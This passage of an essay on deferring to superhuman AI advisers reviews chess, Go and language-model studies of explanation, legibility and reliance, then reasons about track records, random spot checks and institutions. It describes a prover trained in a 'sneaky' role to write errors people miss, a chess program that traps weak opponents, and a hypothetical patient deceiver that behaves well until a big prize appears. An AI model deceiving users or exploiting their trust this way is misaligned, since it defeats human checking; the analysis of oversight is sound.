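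One puzzle involved a queen sacrifice. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without that advance, White would have had a losing position. Part of the reason for a sacrifice can therefore be stated in a sentence, even if proving that it works requires the whole tree of possible moves.

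Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The test on the weaker AlphaZero also removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate patterns. Many of the removed patterns were probably familiar or useless, but the result shows only that some superhuman ideas can be taught to some of the best players. Schut and colleagues also set aside the part of AlphaZero's advantage that comes from calculation, which no lesson could pass on.

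Other ideas may be harder to translate. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its strong play, accuracy fell to 50 to 65 per cent.

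Professional Go players have had ten years to learn from superhuman programs. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fates of different parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Since the program AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, players have kept more connected fights open, as the programs do. This suggests that people can absorb a stronger player's style by studying it. But the trend began around 2008, when programs were much weaker, and we can't tell from the games whether the players understand why the style works.

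According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), such learning should get easier now that models can explain their reasoning in English. The explanations are often poor, though. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models why a chess program preferred one move to another. The models had to state each reason as a rule that was true or false of a position, and Press and Golubev tested the rules on positions the models hadn't seen. A rule scored well only if it was true of positions where the advantage survived and false of positions where it was lost.

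Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1 per cent. One of its rules only checked whether each queen stood on a particular square. The model's score rose to 29.6 per cent, the best of eight models, when it built a stock of rules tested on 200,000 other positions and then chose from them.

Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods. They chose the one with the higher score 61 per cent of the time, with a margin of error that just included 50. On questions where they were unanimous, they chose it 78 per cent of the time. So even experts often couldn't tell a reason that holds up elsewhere from one that only fits the position in front of them.

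### Advice a weaker partner can use

Chess players who copy a program's recommended move often don't know how to follow it up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes programs that avoid this problem. It counts a move as interpretable if and only if a weaker player can continue from it effectively, whether or not anyone can explain the move.

In one of their chess variants, each team has a strong and a weak player, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them plays it. The weak players were programs that imitate people at about the 20th percentile on a chess website. Leading a team, one of the new programs took 66.5 per cent of the points against a team led by the superhuman program Leela, but it took only 14 per cent against Leela in ordinary chess. It evidently gave up some strength to reach positions its partner could handle.

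The same program also did well by setting traps for the weak player on the other team. An agent that can predict a weaker one's next move can use this to help or exploit it, so an adviser whose suggestions are easy to follow may not be on one's side. Hamade and colleagues didn't test human partners, and some of their programs failed with a partner whose style was very different from the one the programs had prepared for.

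Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to make written answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they found that people with limited time struggled to check solutions written by a model trained only to get school mathematics problems right. They then trained a large model to convince a small one, and trained the small one to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The large model had to give a correct solution in half the cases (the "helpful" role) and a wrong one in the other half (the "sneaky" role).

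As training went on, people got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The first result is encouraging because it means that writing for a weak AI system can also make answers clearer to people. The second shows that the same training can teach a model to write errors that people miss. Legibility in this sense reveals whether an answer is correct, but not how the model reached it.

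The helpful model was clearer but solved fewer problems, about 60 per cent compared with 80 for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this trade-off by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a checkable form. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 for the originals and 22.3 for their version of the earlier method. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

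### Explanations that increase reliance

Barak and Edelman's adviser is safer than their chief executive only if people can use its explanations to reject bad advice. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Each participant saw facts about 20 students or workers and judged whether each student had passed a course or each worker earned more than a certain amount. They also saw an AI system's predictions, which were right roughly seven times in ten. Some saw only the predictions, while others also saw neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations.

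The explanations did not measurably change accuracy. People followed the AI system more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and much of the increase came from cases when it was wrong. People who saw only predictions were better at telling good ones from bad. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down without clearly making them more likely to follow the advice.

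The analysis of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, and the tasks gave people little to check. An explanation that a student will probably pass because she studies a lot repeats facts already on the screen and can't show that she is typical. A line of code or a step in a proof would have given people more to test. Still, explanations may lead people to defer to an adviser more often without helping them judge when they should.

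### What a good record supports

If explanations can't settle the matter, Maria has to rely mostly on the adviser's forty correct verdicts. An adviser that was wrong about one house in ten would get forty right in a row only about 1.5 per cent of the time. She can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the adviser is wrong about fewer than roughly 7 per cent of such houses.

This applies only to cases like the forty, which were presumably houses with faults somebody could confirm, such as damp or a history of flooding. Judging the hillside requires a forecast about rock, and the adviser may be much worse at those. This problem is hard to avoid because people most want to defer when they can't check the advice, and a track record contains only cases that someone has checked.

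The record is even weaker evidence about the adviser's aims. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the adviser is a patient deceiver, like the woman in Gorin's example, and will give perfect advice until a large enough prize comes along. An equally competent honest adviser would have the same record, so forty correct verdicts, or even forty thousand, would not help her tell the two apart.

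It helps if people check some of the advice at random and the adviser can't tell which pieces they will check. If they thoroughly check one piece in twenty, an adviser that cheats a hundred times has less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection, but one that cheats only once has a 95 per cent chance. Records and spot checks therefore protect well against many small betrayals but poorly against a single large one.

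How much Maria needs to trust the adviser also depends on what she could lose. Suppose buying the house would save her £30,000 if the hill is stable and cost her £300,000 if it collapses. She should heed the warning if she thinks the chance that it is right is more than one in eleven. If the adviser instead urged her to buy a house that a surveyor had condemned, with the same sums at stake, she would need to be more than ten-elevenths sure that the adviser was right. She therefore needs much less trust to follow cautious advice than risky advice, which an adviser with other aims could exploit by inventing dangers.

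### What institutions add

One reply to these worries is that people already rely on experts they can't fully follow. Patients take drugs whose chemistry they don't understand, and passengers board aircraft they couldn't inspect. According to Baccarini, Gaus thought relying on experts was generally no problem, because the pursuit of knowledge is a social enterprise in which experts have a proper role.

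People seldom rely on an expert's record alone. If Maria hires a surveyor, other surveyors can examine his report, a court can make him pay for negligence, and his insurer can compare claims from thousands of buyers. She can benefit from these checks without understanding geology, as long as she knows that people who do understand it can check his work and have a motive to do so.

Penalties also make betrayal less tempting. An adviser that expects to earn £10,000 from Maria's future business might still mislead her for a £20,000 commission. A likely fine of £50,000 would deter it if it cares about money.

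Some of these protections would work well for AI advisers. One system may advise millions of people, so a regulator could check far more of its forecasts against what happened than a surveyor makes in a lifetime. But a fault in the system could also mislead all those people at once, and asking another copy of it would provide little independent check. The company that sells the system can pay damages, but it's unclear whether a fine or the threat of withdrawal would deter the system itself, because that would depend on its aims, which Maria is unsure about.

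The biggest difference between deferring to a human expert and deferring to a much more capable AI system is who can check the reasoning. A patient can't judge her doctor's reasoning, but another doctor can. If an AI system's argument about a hillside were beyond every human geologist, people would have to rely on other AI systems to check it, and they would then need reasons to trust those systems.
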